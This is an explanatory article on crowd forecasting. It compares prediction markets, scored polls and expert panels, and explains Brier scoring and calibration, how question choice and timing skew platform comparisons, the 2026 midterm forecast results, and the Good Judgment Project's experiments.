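# Why crowd forecasts are more accurate under some designs and with some participants than others

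## What is crowd forecasting, and how is its accuracy measured?

Crowd forecasting means collecting many people's judgments of a future event and combining them into one probability. The event can be an election, a disease outbreak, a football game or a military clash. Gamblers ran large election markets on Wall Street before scientific polling existed. The modern form dates from 1988, when the University of Iowa opened an electronic market on the presidential race between George Bush and Michael Dukakis. From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, funded five university groups to compete at predicting the kinds of events its analysts worry about. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023), who belonged to the winning group, describe the contest in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*.

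Most crowd forecasts come from a prediction market, a prediction poll, a forecasting tournament or an expert panel. A question from the IARPA contest shows how these differ. The winning group, the Good Judgment Project, asked whether China would seize control of the Second Thomas Shoal, a reef in the South China Sea where the Philippines keeps a small garrison, before 1 January 2014. (It did not.)

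### One question, four institutions

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens and nothing if it does not. The project's contract on the shoal paid $100 in play money. Suppose it last traded at $12. A volunteer who put the chance of a seizure at 5% would expect each contract to be worth $5 and so would want to sell. Another, who had read about Chinese ships gathering nearby and put the chance at 30%, would want to buy. Each order stated a price and a number of contracts, and traders could see the six highest bids and the six lowest offers. The forecast was the last price at midnight, Pacific time, so $12 meant 12%. This is a price at which optimists and pessimists agreed to trade, and somebody who thinks the price is right has no reason to trade. It is not an average of what the traders believe, as Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) point out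 in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*

*Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) sets out economists' reasons to expect good forecasts from prediction markets before testing them. Traders earn money by being right, so they have a motive to look for information, and the confident ones stake more. If a panel of experts regularly did better than the market, traders could profit by copying the panel, and their trades would move the price until the panel lost its advantage.

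Traders' rewards depend on the venue. On a commercial market, traders keep their profits and bear their losses. The Good Judgment Project recruited volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree, many through professional societies and alumni associations, and gave each trader $10,000 of play money, as Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) report in *Crowd Prediction Systems*. Anyone who traded on at least 25 questions received a $250 gift card, regardless of performance. The top earners got a place on the leaderboard and a chance to join an elite group the next season. Venues that expect few traders often use an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price, so that people can trade without waiting for someone to take the other side.

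In a prediction poll, participants state probabilities instead of trading. Other volunteers from the same pool entered a probability for each question, such as 4%, and could change it as often as they liked until the question closed. They received the same gift card, but their leaderboard ranked them on accuracy instead of earnings. A formula then combined their answers into one probability. The simplest formula is the mean. The forecasting website Metaculus publishes a time-weighted median as its community prediction, according to its *Scores FAQ*. The Good Judgment Project kept only the more recent forecasts, gave more weight to people with good records, and extremized the result, pushing the combined probability away from 50% because an average tends to be too cautious.

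Organisers of a prediction poll normally wait for the outcome before they award prizes, but they can award them earlier. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* describes a survey in which people judged whether published findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the work. The organisers estimated each person's accuracy from the other participants' answers and paid the top four in each batch of ten claims $80, $40, $20 and $20 without waiting for the replications.

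In a prediction poll, people say what they think will happen, and their answers are scored for accuracy. This differs from an opinion poll, where people say what they want or how they will vote and their answers aren't scored.

A forecasting tournament is a contest in which many forecasters answer the same questions and the organisers rank them by accuracy. The shoal question was one of 147 in its season. IARPA ranked the university groups against one another and let them use any method. Inside the Good Judgment Project, the top 2% of each season's forecasters became "superforecasters". The crowd forecast is usually calculated with the same sort of formula as in a prediction poll, and many writers use "forecasting tournament" and "prediction poll" interchangeably. A tournament's ranking also shows, over many questions, who is good at forecasting. On Metaculus, a forecaster's share of the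 prize money is proportional to the square of a total score measured against the other entrants, so twice the score brings four times the money. The site also hides the community prediction at the start of many tournament questions, because otherwise people could do well by copying it.

For an expert panel on the shoal, an organiser might invite a dozen specialists in Chinese naval policy. They are chosen for their knowledge of the subject and may never have made a scored forecast. Each gives a probability, often with reasons, and in many panels they then discuss the question and revise their forecasts. The organiser reports the mean or the median. Any fee is usually flat, so a bad forecast doesn't reduce an expert's pay, though it may harm their reputation.

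### What "markets beat polls" can mean

When news reports compare markets with polls, "polls" almost always means opinion polls. After the US midterm elections of November 2026, Williams (2026), in *Prediction markets vs. polls*, reported that markets had largely outperformed late polls in picking the winners of several key races. Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) quoted a New York Times analysis that was less favorable to markets. It found that for most of the race they did no better than election forecasts, which turn polling and other indicators into odds, and that they did better only as Election Day approached and the polling became outdated. Dana and colleagues also use "polls" in their title, but they compared market prices with probabilities that people stated directly.

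How well a prediction market compares with opinion polls depends on whether the polls are taken at face value or adjusted for how early they were conducted. Erikson and Wlezien (2008), in *Are Political Markets Really Superior to Polls as Election Predictors?*, studied the Iowa market in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Its prices missed the final vote share by 2.41 percentage points on average, while the latest polls missed by 4.46. But a poll in May records how people would vote in May, and early leads fade. Using elections back to 1952, Erikson and Wlezien estimated that less than four-tenths of a lead held 200 days before the election survives until November. They then projected each result from the polls, using only data available at the time. The projections were closer than the market's prices in three of the five elections. Poll-based probabilities of who would win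 were also more accurate than the market's in all four elections for which Iowa ran a contract on the winner.

### Why combining judgments helps

A combined forecast can draw on what different people know. One forecaster may follow Philippine supply runs to the shoal and another the budget of the Chinese coastguard. People also make errors that have little to do with the event, such as misreading a headline or choosing a round number. If those errors are independent, some make forecasts too high and others too low, and averaging cancels most of them.

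Averaging forecasts reduces error much more when the forecasters' errors are independent. Suppose each forecaster's error has a standard deviation σ of 20 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the error of the average of n forecasts has a standard deviation of σ/√n, which is 2 points for a hundred people. If any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average's error is σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). With ρ at 0.25, the standard deviation is about 10 points for a hundred forecasters and barely lower for ten thousand. Averaging does not reduce an error that everyone makes equally, such as one caused by all of them believing the same false report.

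When accuracy is measured by squared error, a simple average of forecasts never does worse than its members do on average, and it gains more the more they disagree. Suppose two forecasters give an event probabilities of 50% and 90%, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.25 and 0.01, which average 0.13, while the average forecast of 70% has a squared error of 0.09. The difference of 0.04 is the variance of the two forecasts, and this equality holds for any number of forecasters and either outcome. The average can still be less accurate than the best member, as it is here. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) found that a simple average may lose its advantage when the individual it is compared with can be picked by skill instead of at random, though some weighting fixed in advance will always restore it.

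*Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale* reports experiments in which nearly 2,000 people gave more than 500,000 answers. The crowd did better than its average member over all the questions together, but the results varied a lot from question to question, and social influence sometimes led people to herd and made the crowd worse. According to Mellers and colleagues, simple averages beat typical individuals in the Good Judgment Project's data almost entirely because averaging cancelled noise. They also stress how much forecasters' information overlaps. When forecasters have all read the same articles, the crowd knows about as much as one person.

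### Scoring the forecasts

A 12% forecast for the shoal was neither right nor wrong when nothing happened, so accuracy has to be measured over many questions. The usual measure is the Brier score, which Brier (1950), a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, proposed in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* to score rain forecasts. For a yes/no question it is (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The 12% forecast therefore scores 0.0144. The score for a set of questions is the average, and lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who is always certain of the wrong answer scores 1, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

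Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by reporting something other than what they believed. If someone believes an event has a 70% chance and reports a probability r, their expected score is 0.7(1 − r)² + 0.3r², which is lowest, and therefore best, when r is 0.7. Reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, compared with 0.30 for reporting 100%. If the score were the unsquared difference between forecast and outcome, the same forecaster would do best by reporting 100%. Statisticians call a score "proper" if forecasters do best, on average, by reporting what they believe.

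Brier scores are hard to interpret because their units are squared. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, suggest taking the square root. Someone who always says 70% for events that happen and 30% for events that do not has a Brier score of 0.09, which has a square root of 0.3.

A Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about one in five of the events to which a forecaster gives 20% should happen. Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate the events that happen from those that do not. Suppose that seven of ten events happen. A forecaster who says 70% for all ten is perfectly calibrated and scores (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49)/10 = 0.21. Another forecaster, who says 90% for the seven that happen and 10% for the three that do not,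 is slightly miscalibrated, because the 90% events happen every time and the 10% events never do, but gets a better score of 0.01.

The Brier score equals calibration error minus discrimination plus uncertainty. If forecasts are grouped by their stated probability, calibration error is the average squared gap between a forecast's probability and the share of events in its group that happened. Discrimination is the average squared gap between that group's share and the overall share of events that happened. Uncertainty is the overall share multiplied by one minus that share, here 0.7 × 0.3. *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* (Decker, 2026) uses this breakdown to compare markets with other forecasts.

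| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% for every event | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 90% for the seven, 10% for the three | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| 50% for every event | 0.04 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

Good calibration alone is easy to achieve. Goel and colleagues give the example of New York, where it rains or snows on about 121 days a year. Someone who forecasts a 33% chance every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. They found a real case in American football, where a rule that gave the home team a 58% chance in every game had the same calibration error as the Las Vegas betting market. The rule had no discrimination, because it gave every game the same probability. The market's advantage came entirely from telling games apart, and it was modest, with a Brier score of about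 0.21 against 0.24. *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026) bases its claim on a study that found good calibration across about a million resolved questions, which does not by itself show good discrimination.

The uncertainty term depends only on how often the events happen. Someone who answers every question with the overall share of events that happen will score 0.21 if that share is 70%, but under 0.05 if it is 5%. Raw Brier scores from different sets of questions are therefore not comparable.

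Scoring scales also differ. Brier's original version adds the squared error on "yes" to the squared error on "no", so it runs from 0 to 2 and doubles every score on a yes/no question. In Brier's paper, a forecast of 30% every day scores 0.42 when it rains on three days out of ten, which is the mirror image of the example above. Atanasov and colleagues and Dana and colleagues both use this scale. Metaculus uses the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, which is also proper but penalizes confident mistakes far more. Moving from 99% to 99.9% raises a forecaster's score by 0.009 if the event happens and lowers it by 2.3 if it does not.

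Accuracy scores also depend on when forecasts are made. Questions in the Good Judgment Project often stayed open for months, so the project scored the forecast in effect on each day and averaged the scores. A forecaster who reached the right answer in the first week therefore scored better than one who reached it in the last. Under this rule, a venue that lists its questions shortly before they resolve will also tend to look more accurate than one that lists them a year ahead.

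Two venues can differ in accuracy because they ask different questions, even if their forecasters are equally skilled. The mechanism can also cause a gap, since people trade at some venues and state probabilities at others, and venues differ in how they arrive at one number. The stakes may matter, since some forecasters risk their own money and others play for points. The participants may matter too, since they range from self-selected gamblers to an elite whose skill has been tested. Law and country may also play a part because they affect who may trade, on what and for how much. The Iowa market and Intrade, a commercial exchange, both ran contracts on the 2004 election, but the Iowa market limited each person's investment to $500 and Intrade had no limit.

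## How much of the gap between platforms comes from the questions they ask?

Two equally skilled forecasting platforms can get very different overall scores if one asks easier questions. In an invented example, both have a Brier score of 0.05 on easy questions and 0.25 on hard ones, where their forecasts do no better than always saying 50%. If 80% of the first platform's questions are easy, its overall score is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.09. If only 20% of the second platform's questions are easy, it scores 0.21. Judged by overall score, the first would look more than twice as accurate.

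A platform can even be more accurate on every type of question and still have a worse overall score. If the second platform improved to 0.04 on easy questions and 0.20 on hard ones, it would beat the first on both, but its overall score would still be about 0.17, against 0.09 for the first.

A platform's scores also depend on how it divides up a question. Suppose twenty people are running for a party's nomination and the platform lists a yes/no contract on each. Someone who knows nothing and says 5% for all twenty gets an average Brier score of 0.0475, because nineteen of the contracts resolve "no". If the platform instead asked which of two finalists would win, the same person would say 50% and score 0.25.

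Platforms list different mixes of questions. In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Le (2026) collected 353 million trades made through the end of 2025 on the two largest commercial venues, Kalshi (overseen by US regulators) and Polymarket (run on a blockchain). Weather made up about 13% of Kalshi's contracts and politics 3%. Polymarket had hardly any weather contracts and twice Kalshi's share of politics contracts, and about two-fifths of its contracts were miscellaneous, covering celebrity events, technology launches and memes. On Kalshi, 24% of weather contracts resolved "yes", compared with 41% of sports contracts. A forecaster who knew only those two rates would score 0.18 on weather and 0.24 on sports.

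### Calibration by subject and time left

Question difficulty affects calibration less than it affects the Brier score, since a platform that lists only hard questions can still be perfectly calibrated. The study behind Tabarrok's claim that prediction markets are accurate measures calibration. Dickerson, Shinitzky, Peer and colleagues (2026) gathered about one million resolved questions from Polymarket, Kalshi, Metaculus and the play-money market Manifold. The questions covered twelve domains, including business, elections and geopolitics, and the forecasts were made hours to years before the outcome. The study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), and an earlier version is titled *The knowability of the future*.

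Events that the platforms put at p% happened about p% of the time, across the platforms and in many of the domains. The earlier version reports that forecasts became well calibrated long before the outcome. But forecasts were systematically too high or too low in what the PNAS version calls "highly consequential areas". The earlier version suggested that the future may be knowable sooner and more broadly than people assume. The PNAS version concludes more cautiously that the platforms give informative estimates.

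Overall calibration can hide errors that cancel out, as Le's analysis of Kalshi shows. Le grouped trades by subject, time left and trade size, and fitted the equation log(q/(1 − q)) = a + b × log(p/(1 − p)) in each group, where p is the price and q is how often the event happened. If a is zero and b is 1, prices match frequencies. A b above 1 means prices are too close to 50%, so favorites win more often than their prices imply, while a b below 1 means prices are too extreme.

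| Subject (Kalshi) | Last hour | 12–24 hours left | 2 days to a week | Over a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.74 |
| Cryptocurrency prices | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.89 | 1.07 | 0.96 |

*Le's estimates of b.*

A political contract that trades at 70 cents a week before it resolves has odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33 to 1. Raising those odds to the power 1.83 gives about 4.7 to 1, so the event should happen about 83% of the time (ignoring *a*). For a weather contract at 70 cents in its last hour, the same calculation with its own exponent gives about 64%. A pool with two such weather contracts for every political one would resolve "yes" about 70% of the time and look well calibrated, even though the political contracts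 were priced too low and the weather contracts too high.

Le suggests that political markets attract people with strong and opposite convictions, whose trades keep the price near the middle, and that weather traders overreact to new forecasts. The trading data can't separate these hypotheses from other explanations. In Kalshi's political markets, larger trades were less well calibrated, with b at 1.74 for trades of more than 100 contracts and 1.19 for single contracts. On Polymarket the pattern was weaker and could be due to chance.

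The 353 million trades amount to fewer independent observations, because all the trades in a contract share one outcome and many contracts belong to one event. When Le allowed for this, the standard errors grew about fiftyfold, and roughly half of the variation in b was noise. The political result still held, and it also appeared on Polymarket, where b averaged 1.45 for politics and 1.06 for both sports and cryptocurrency.

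A market can be poorly calibrated and still forecast well. Of Le's six subjects, politics had the worst calibration but the best Brier score, 0.119, while sports was almost perfectly calibrated but had the worst score, 0.185. The difference came mainly from discrimination, which was 0.147 for politics and only 0.063 for sports, as the uncertainty term was almost the same for both. Correcting the political prices perfectly would have improved their score by just 0.024, to about 0.095. Many political contracts have a clear favorite, whereas a game between two well-matched teams is hard for even skilled traders to call, and the uncertainty term doesn't capture that kind of difficulty.

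*Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (Crosier, 2026) studied five years of Kalshi contracts on temperatures in seven American cities. Each contract covers a range, such as 82–83°F, so the prices together imply a forecast. By the end of the first hour of trading, that forecast had an error about 10% smaller than that of the best single public forecast, the National Blend of Models, and it was more accurate in six of the seven cities. This is compatible with Le's finding, since traders can forecast tomorrow's temperature well and still be overconfident. On infectious disease, however, *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (Dudley and Magdaleno, 2026) found that markets were less accurate than simple statistical rules.

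### When the clock sets the score

In August 2026 Kalshi released a study of 2.3 million bets from its launch in 2021 to the middle of 2026. *Kalshi banks on its predictions' accuracy* (Hoffman, 2026) reports that Kalshi's prices had a Brier score of 0.02 just before a market closed and about 0.09 three months earlier. The prices were most accurate on elections and economic indicators, and less accurate on sports and on "mentions" markets, where people bet on which words President Trump will say. Kalshi's own researchers did the study, using public data, while the company was trying to shed its casino reputation and persuade Wall Street to rely on its prices.

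Kalshi's headline score of 0.02 partly reflects when the researchers measured it, since most of the relevant news is already out on the day of an election or a central-bank meeting. Le's scores for the same exchange range from 0.119 to 0.185 across six subjects, six to nine times as high. Le counted trades made at any time before the outcome, gave more weight to larger trades and left out prices below 5 cents and above 95. Neither method is wrong, but a rival that scored 0.10 under Le's rules would look five times worse than Kalshi's headline figure, even though it had beaten Kalshi in all six subjects.

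Hoffman adds that Kalshi's scores are on par with those of superforecasters, citing the Forecasting Research Institute. The comparison is fair only if the superforecasters answered the same questions, equally far ahead of the outcome. Otherwise the scores could match only because one group had harder questions or forecast further in advance.

Comparing each platform with a benchmark forecast of the same events partly corrects for differences in question difficulty, since a hard question raises the error of both. Decker did this and found that markets consistently beat the benchmarks, except in sports, where the benchmark was the odds in other betting markets. For geopolitics, one benchmark was ViEWS, a forecast of combat deaths from Uppsala University. But a weak benchmark makes the market look better than it is. A more direct method is to compare two platforms' forecasts for the same question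 on the same day.

### The same races on the same day

The US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 came close to a comparison on identical questions, because markets, statistical models and professional forecasters all gave probabilities for the same contests.

Even here, the question's wording and the forecast's date can change a platform's score. *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip* (Hanson, 2026) reports that Democrats ended with 56 Senate seats, including two senators who sit with the party but are not Democrats. A contract on whether Democrats would win at least 55 seats would resolve "yes" if its rules counted those two and "no" if they didn't. Polymarket gave the Democrat in Kansas a 38% chance on 26 October and 53% on 2 November. He won, so its squared error on that race was 0.38 on the first date and 0.22 on the second.

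Comparisons that count correct winners, as Williams's did, ignore how much probability each forecast gave the winner. A market that gave a winner 51% scores the same as one that gave the same winner 95%. The New York Times analysis that Political Wire quoted scored the probabilities for each contest instead. It found that markets did no better than models until late in the race. *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster* (Morris, 2026) reports that in this analysis the Times ranked the model of FiftyPlusOne, a polling and forecasting site, ahead of both the markets and the other models over the whole cycle, and that the markets beat it on individual races only in the final days. Morris works on that model, and the site sells its forecasts.

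Morris also argues that the Times understated the model's lead by leaving out forecasts of which party would control each chamber. *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* lists the final chances of a Democratic Senate as 82% from Silver Bulletin (Nate Silver's site), 79% from FiftyPlusOne, 76% from Polymarket, 75.5% from Kalshi and a coin flip from The Economist. The first four had Brier scores of 0.032, 0.043, 0.056 and 0.060. Since the Democrats won, this ranking only shows who gave them the highest chance. The claim that FiftyPlusOne beat Kalshi on Senate control on all 95 days from August to the election has the same problem. Those are 95 forecasts of one event, and a model that favored the Democrats more than Kalshi did throughout would win every day or lose every day, depending on the result.

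The ranking also changed with the question. Silver's model did better than Polymarket at forecasting control of both chambers, but *Polymarket vs FLIPR House predictions* (2026), a post on the mathematician's blog Mark's Math, reports that Polymarket did better than the same model on individual House races. The post warns against drawing general conclusions from one contest.

In *When Do Prediction Markets Improve Election Forecasts?*, Rossbach (2026) tested whether averaging market prices with a model built on polls and background conditions gave better forecasts than the model alone, using Senate and governors' races from 2022 and 2024. The set of races was the same at every date, so changes in accuracy over time couldn't come from changes in the questions. Ninety days before the election, averaging cut the model's Brier score by 28% in both years. At thirty days, the reduction was 5% in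 2022 and 14% in 2024. On the day before the election, averaging made the forecast worse in 2022 and made little difference in 2024. The early gains were larger in competitive races and in those with few polls.

This seems to conflict with the Times, which found that markets performed best late in the campaign. Part of the difference comes from what the two analyses measured. A market that is no more accurate than a model can still improve the model's forecast when the two are combined, as long as they make different mistakes. They probably do in September, when there are few polls. The results for the final days are harder to reconcile. Markets pulled ahead of the models in 2026, but in the two earlier elections they had nothing useful to add by then. With only three elections, it's hard to say which is normal.

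### What sixteen Senate races can show

The day after the election, Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project and sells its superforecasters' predictions, published *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026). It compares the two sets of forecasts for 16 races, both taken on 2 November. The superforecasters scored 0.086 and Polymarket 0.101. Good Judgment calculated these scores assuming that the Democrat Mary Peltola would win in Alaska, where votes were still being counted. The Associated Press called the race for her on 17 November, so the scores stand. Had she lost, they would have been 0.108 and 0.130.

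The 0.015 gap is small next to the effects of question choice and timing. Kalshi's score changed by 0.07 between three months before the close and the close itself, and Le found a difference of 0.066 between its politics and sports markets. On Senate control, Polymarket and Kalshi were only 0.004 apart. These numbers come from different studies, so they can't be combined to calculate what share of the gap question choice and timing explain, but they suggest that much of the gap between two platforms' published scores could come from the questions and the dates.

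Five races account for nearly all of the 0.015. The table gives each forecaster's probability for the Democrat, who won each race, and the difference between the two squared errors.

| Race | Superforecasters | Polymarket | Superforecasters' advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 52% | 43% | 0.095 |
| South Carolina | 30% | 26% | 0.058 |
| Ohio | 85% | 74% | 0.045 |
| Michigan | 84% | 75% | 0.037 |
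| Kansas | 55% | 53% | 0.018 |

The advantages in these five races add up to about 0.25, close to the total gap of 0.24 (0.015 per race over 16 races). In the other eleven races the differences roughly cancelled out, with Polymarket closer to the result in Maine, Nebraska and Alaska. Iowa was the only race in which the two platforms favored different candidates, and both forecasts were near 50%. If the Democrat had lost Iowa and the other results had stayed the same, the gap would have shrunk to about 0.004 per race.

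In all five races the superforecasters were more optimistic about the Democrat, in a year when Democrats did better than almost everyone expected. This may reflect five separate good judgments or one correct guess about the national mood. Senate races tend to move together because voters everywhere react to the same president and economy. If the advantage in any two races had a correlation of 0.25 (an illustrative figure), 16 races would carry as much information as 16/(1 + 15 × 0.25), or about 3.4, independent ones. In a year when the polls had overstated support for Democrats, the same lean would have put the superforecasters behind.

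Comparisons are firmer evidence when the questions don't share a common swing. Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket’s “Most Accurate” Claim* compares forecasts of interest-rate decisions by four central banks, matched by meeting, outcome and day. The superforecasters scored 0.135 and Polymarket 0.159 over 1,756 daily forecasts, and the superforecasters were ahead on 76% of days. Good Judgment also chose this test, and the daily forecasts before a meeting all share one result, so the number of meetings matters more than the number of days. But the meetings were held on different dates by different committees, so a lucky lean in one direction is less likely to explain the result than in the Senate races.

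## Are markets more accurate than scored surveys of forecasters?

The Good Judgment Project ran prediction markets and prediction polls on the same questions at the same time, so neither had easier questions. In most of its experiments, it also randomly assigned people to trade or to state probabilities. Platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus attract different people, so a gap between their scores could be due to the people rather than the forecasting method. Random assignment removes that problem, which makes the project's four seasons the best evidence on whether markets are more accurate than polls.

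The Good Judgment Project's success in the IARPA tournament doesn't show whether markets are more accurate than surveys, because the project changed several things at once. It beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, according to a passage quoted in AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, attribute the lead to training against common biases, incentives for rigorous thinking in teams and markets, elite teams of the best forecasters, and better formulas for combining forecasts. The project's experiments test these separately.

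### Trading or stating a probability

In its first season, the Good Judgment Project randomly assigned more than 2,000 people to forecast alone, forecast alone while seeing others' forecasts, trade in a market, or work in online teams whose members had to justify their forecasts to one another. Ungar, Mellors and colleagues (2012) report in *The Good Judgment Project* that the market was more accurate than a plain average of the team members' forecasts, and that both were more accurate than an average of forecasts from people working alone. Letting people see the crowd's forecasts helped about as much as having them trade. Part of a market's advantage may therefore be that traders can learn what others think from the price.

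The team polls became the most accurate method when the project used its weighting and extremizing formula, instead of a plain average, to combine the team forecasts.

*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues, 2017) reports a larger test from the second and third seasons, with more than 2,400 people and 261 events. In both seasons, market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the poll forecasts, but team polls with the full formula were more accurate than the market. Atanasov puts the reduction in error at 10–20% in Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction*. According to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, the project had moved its superforecasters into a separate group before each season, so they don't explain the polls' advantage.

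The polls' advantage was largest at the start of long-running questions. A trader who buys a contract that resolves in ten months ties up money that could go into bets with a quicker payoff. Poll participants have no such reason to wait, because they state probabilities without putting up money.

People who worked in teams also made better forecasts individually. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) compared forecasts from the last week of questions that had been open for at least a month. In the second season, people without training averaged 0.26 on the 0 to 2 scale if they worked alone and 0.16 if they worked in teams. Team members who posted more comments were slightly more accurate. *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick*, a study of the forecasters' online discussions, found that the more cooperative teams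 did better, as did those that reasoned more explicitly in probabilities.

*Psychological Strategies* attributes these gains to teamwork and training, but *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* disputes this. It reanalyzes the same data with a statistical model that estimates each person's underlying ability, and finds that the original interpretation no longer fits once the model controls for extraneous variables. This casts doubt on whether teams make people better forecasters, but it matters less for the comparison with markets, which scores each system's combined forecast.

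### How the formula turns many answers into one

The formula first discards old forecasts. Questions stayed open for about three months on average, and without this step, a 15% forecast that a volunteer made in July and never updated would still count in December. For most of the project's polls, the formula used only the most recent 20% of forecasts.

Next, the formula gives more weight to people with good records. Dana and colleagues describe one version, which scores each person's past accuracy from 0.1 for the worst to 1 for the best and raises that score to the fourth power. The best forecaster then counts 10,000 times as much as the worst, and about eleven times as much as someone halfway between them. In the fourth season's ordinary teams, the most accurate forecaster had about 16 times the weight of the median one. Atanasov writes that a record of about twenty questions is enough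 to make such weights useful. The formula also gave more weight to people who updated often and in small steps, because they tended to be accurate.

Markets give good traders more weight, because they accumulate money and can place larger bets. But each trader also decides how much to stake on each question, based on how much they think they know compared with everyone else, and people turned out to judge this poorly. In the polls, those who rated themselves expert on a topic were not reliably more accurate than those who gave themselves modest ratings. Atanasov later found that traders often misjudged when to bet heavily and when to bet little.

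The last step is extremizing. If p is the weighted average, the formula replaces it with

p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

where a is a number greater than 1. In the fourth season, the project used an a of 1.5 for ordinary teams. An average of 0.7 then becomes 0.586/(0.586 + 0.164), which is about 0.78. An average of 12% becomes about 5%, and 50% stays where it is. In terms of odds, the formula raises them to the power a, just as Le's equation does with b when its other term is zero.

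Ungar and colleagues explain why an average needs this push. Suppose half the crowd knows a lot about a question and says 90%, while the other half knows nothing and sensibly says 50%. The average is 70%, although the uninformed half has given no reason to doubt the informed half. Errors also fall mostly on one side. If the right answer is 90%, a forecaster can be at most 10 points too high but as much as 90 points too low.

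The right amount of extremizing depends on how much the forecasters' knowledge overlaps. If everyone has the same information and says 70%, the combined forecast should arguably stay at 70%. Ungar and colleagues made this point too, and did not think any one value of a was best for all questions. They used values of 3 to 4 in the first season, much higher than in later seasons. The project's superforecasters, who worked in teams and followed the questions closely, needed only 1.32 in the fourth season.

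Extremizing each person's forecast before averaging, rather than after, worked poorly, partly because the calculation fails for forecasts of 0% or 100%. The median, which needs no extremizing, was the second most accurate method, close behind the full procedure.

### Asking traders what they believe

Random assignment makes the two groups similar, but only the traders can watch the price. Dana and colleagues removed this difference in the third season by collecting both kinds of forecast from the same people. The study covered 113 yes/no questions and 535 traders, who had to state how likely they thought an event was before they could place an order. The researchers could then compare the market's price with what its traders said they believed.

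| Forecast | Brier score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Market price | 0.227 |
| Beliefs, plain average | 0.283 |
| Beliefs, most recent 20% only | 0.249 |
| The same, weighted by record | 0.217 |
| The same, extremized (full formula) | 0.210 |
| Average of the price and the full formula | 0.210 |

The plain average was clearly less accurate than the price, as it had been in the larger experiment. Most of the formula's improvement came from dropping old forecasts and weighting people by their records. Extremizing added little, though it had been the most useful step in the first season. The two results are hard to compare because Dana and colleagues added extremizing last, after the other steps had already removed much of the error. They took the formula's settings from earlier data, so they could not tune it to fit the answers.

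With the full formula, the beliefs scored slightly better than the price, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). It was also small, equivalent to always giving the correct answer a probability of 67.6% for the formula and 66.3% for the market. The average of the price and the beliefs beat the price more consistently, on 85% of the questions, and that difference was significant (p = 0.004).

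If prices already reflected everything that traders knew, as economic theory predicts, adding traders' beliefs to them would not have helped. Dana and colleagues tested whether the missing information came from people whose orders nobody had accepted, since an unfilled order doesn't set the price. Leaving out those people's beliefs made no difference, so it didn't. Timing mattered more, with beliefs ahead of the price in the first half of a question's life (0.232 against 0.271) and the price slightly ahead in the second half (0.185 against 0.191). Beliefs also did better when the gap between the highest bid and the lowest offer was wide, a sign of a thin market.

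The traders had no reward for stating their beliefs accurately, and 16% of their orders contradicted the beliefs they had just stated, such as buying at $65 after putting the chance at 45%. Some of these orders were probably made to cash in earlier bets. Careless answers would make the beliefs look less informative than they were. But the traders were highly educated and motivated, and had no reason to lie. The study took its questions from one of the two seasons used for the 2017 result, so it does not independently confirm that result.

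### Markets with few traders

Both studies used order-book markets, in which traders deal only with one another. If the highest bid for the shoal contract is $5 and the lowest offer is $20, the last price can stay at $12 for weeks, even after news that everyone agrees makes a seizure less likely. Thin markets are prone to this problem, which makes trading even less attractive to newcomers.

The economist Robin Hanson designed the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR) for such markets. Under this rule, an automated market maker sets its price from the number of contracts it has sold. If it has sold y "yes" contracts and n "no" contracts, each paying $100, the price of "yes" is

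$100 × e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

The operator chooses b, which determines how far a trade moves the price. The Good Judgment Project set it at 250. On a new question the price is $50. If someone buys 100 "yes" contracts, y/b becomes 0.4 and the price rises to 100 × 1.492/(1.492 + 1), or $59.87. The buyer pays about $55 per contract on average, because the price rises during the purchase. Another 100 contracts would raise the price to $69. The first 100 contracts would have raised the price to only $52.50 if b had been 1,000, and to $88 if b had been 50.

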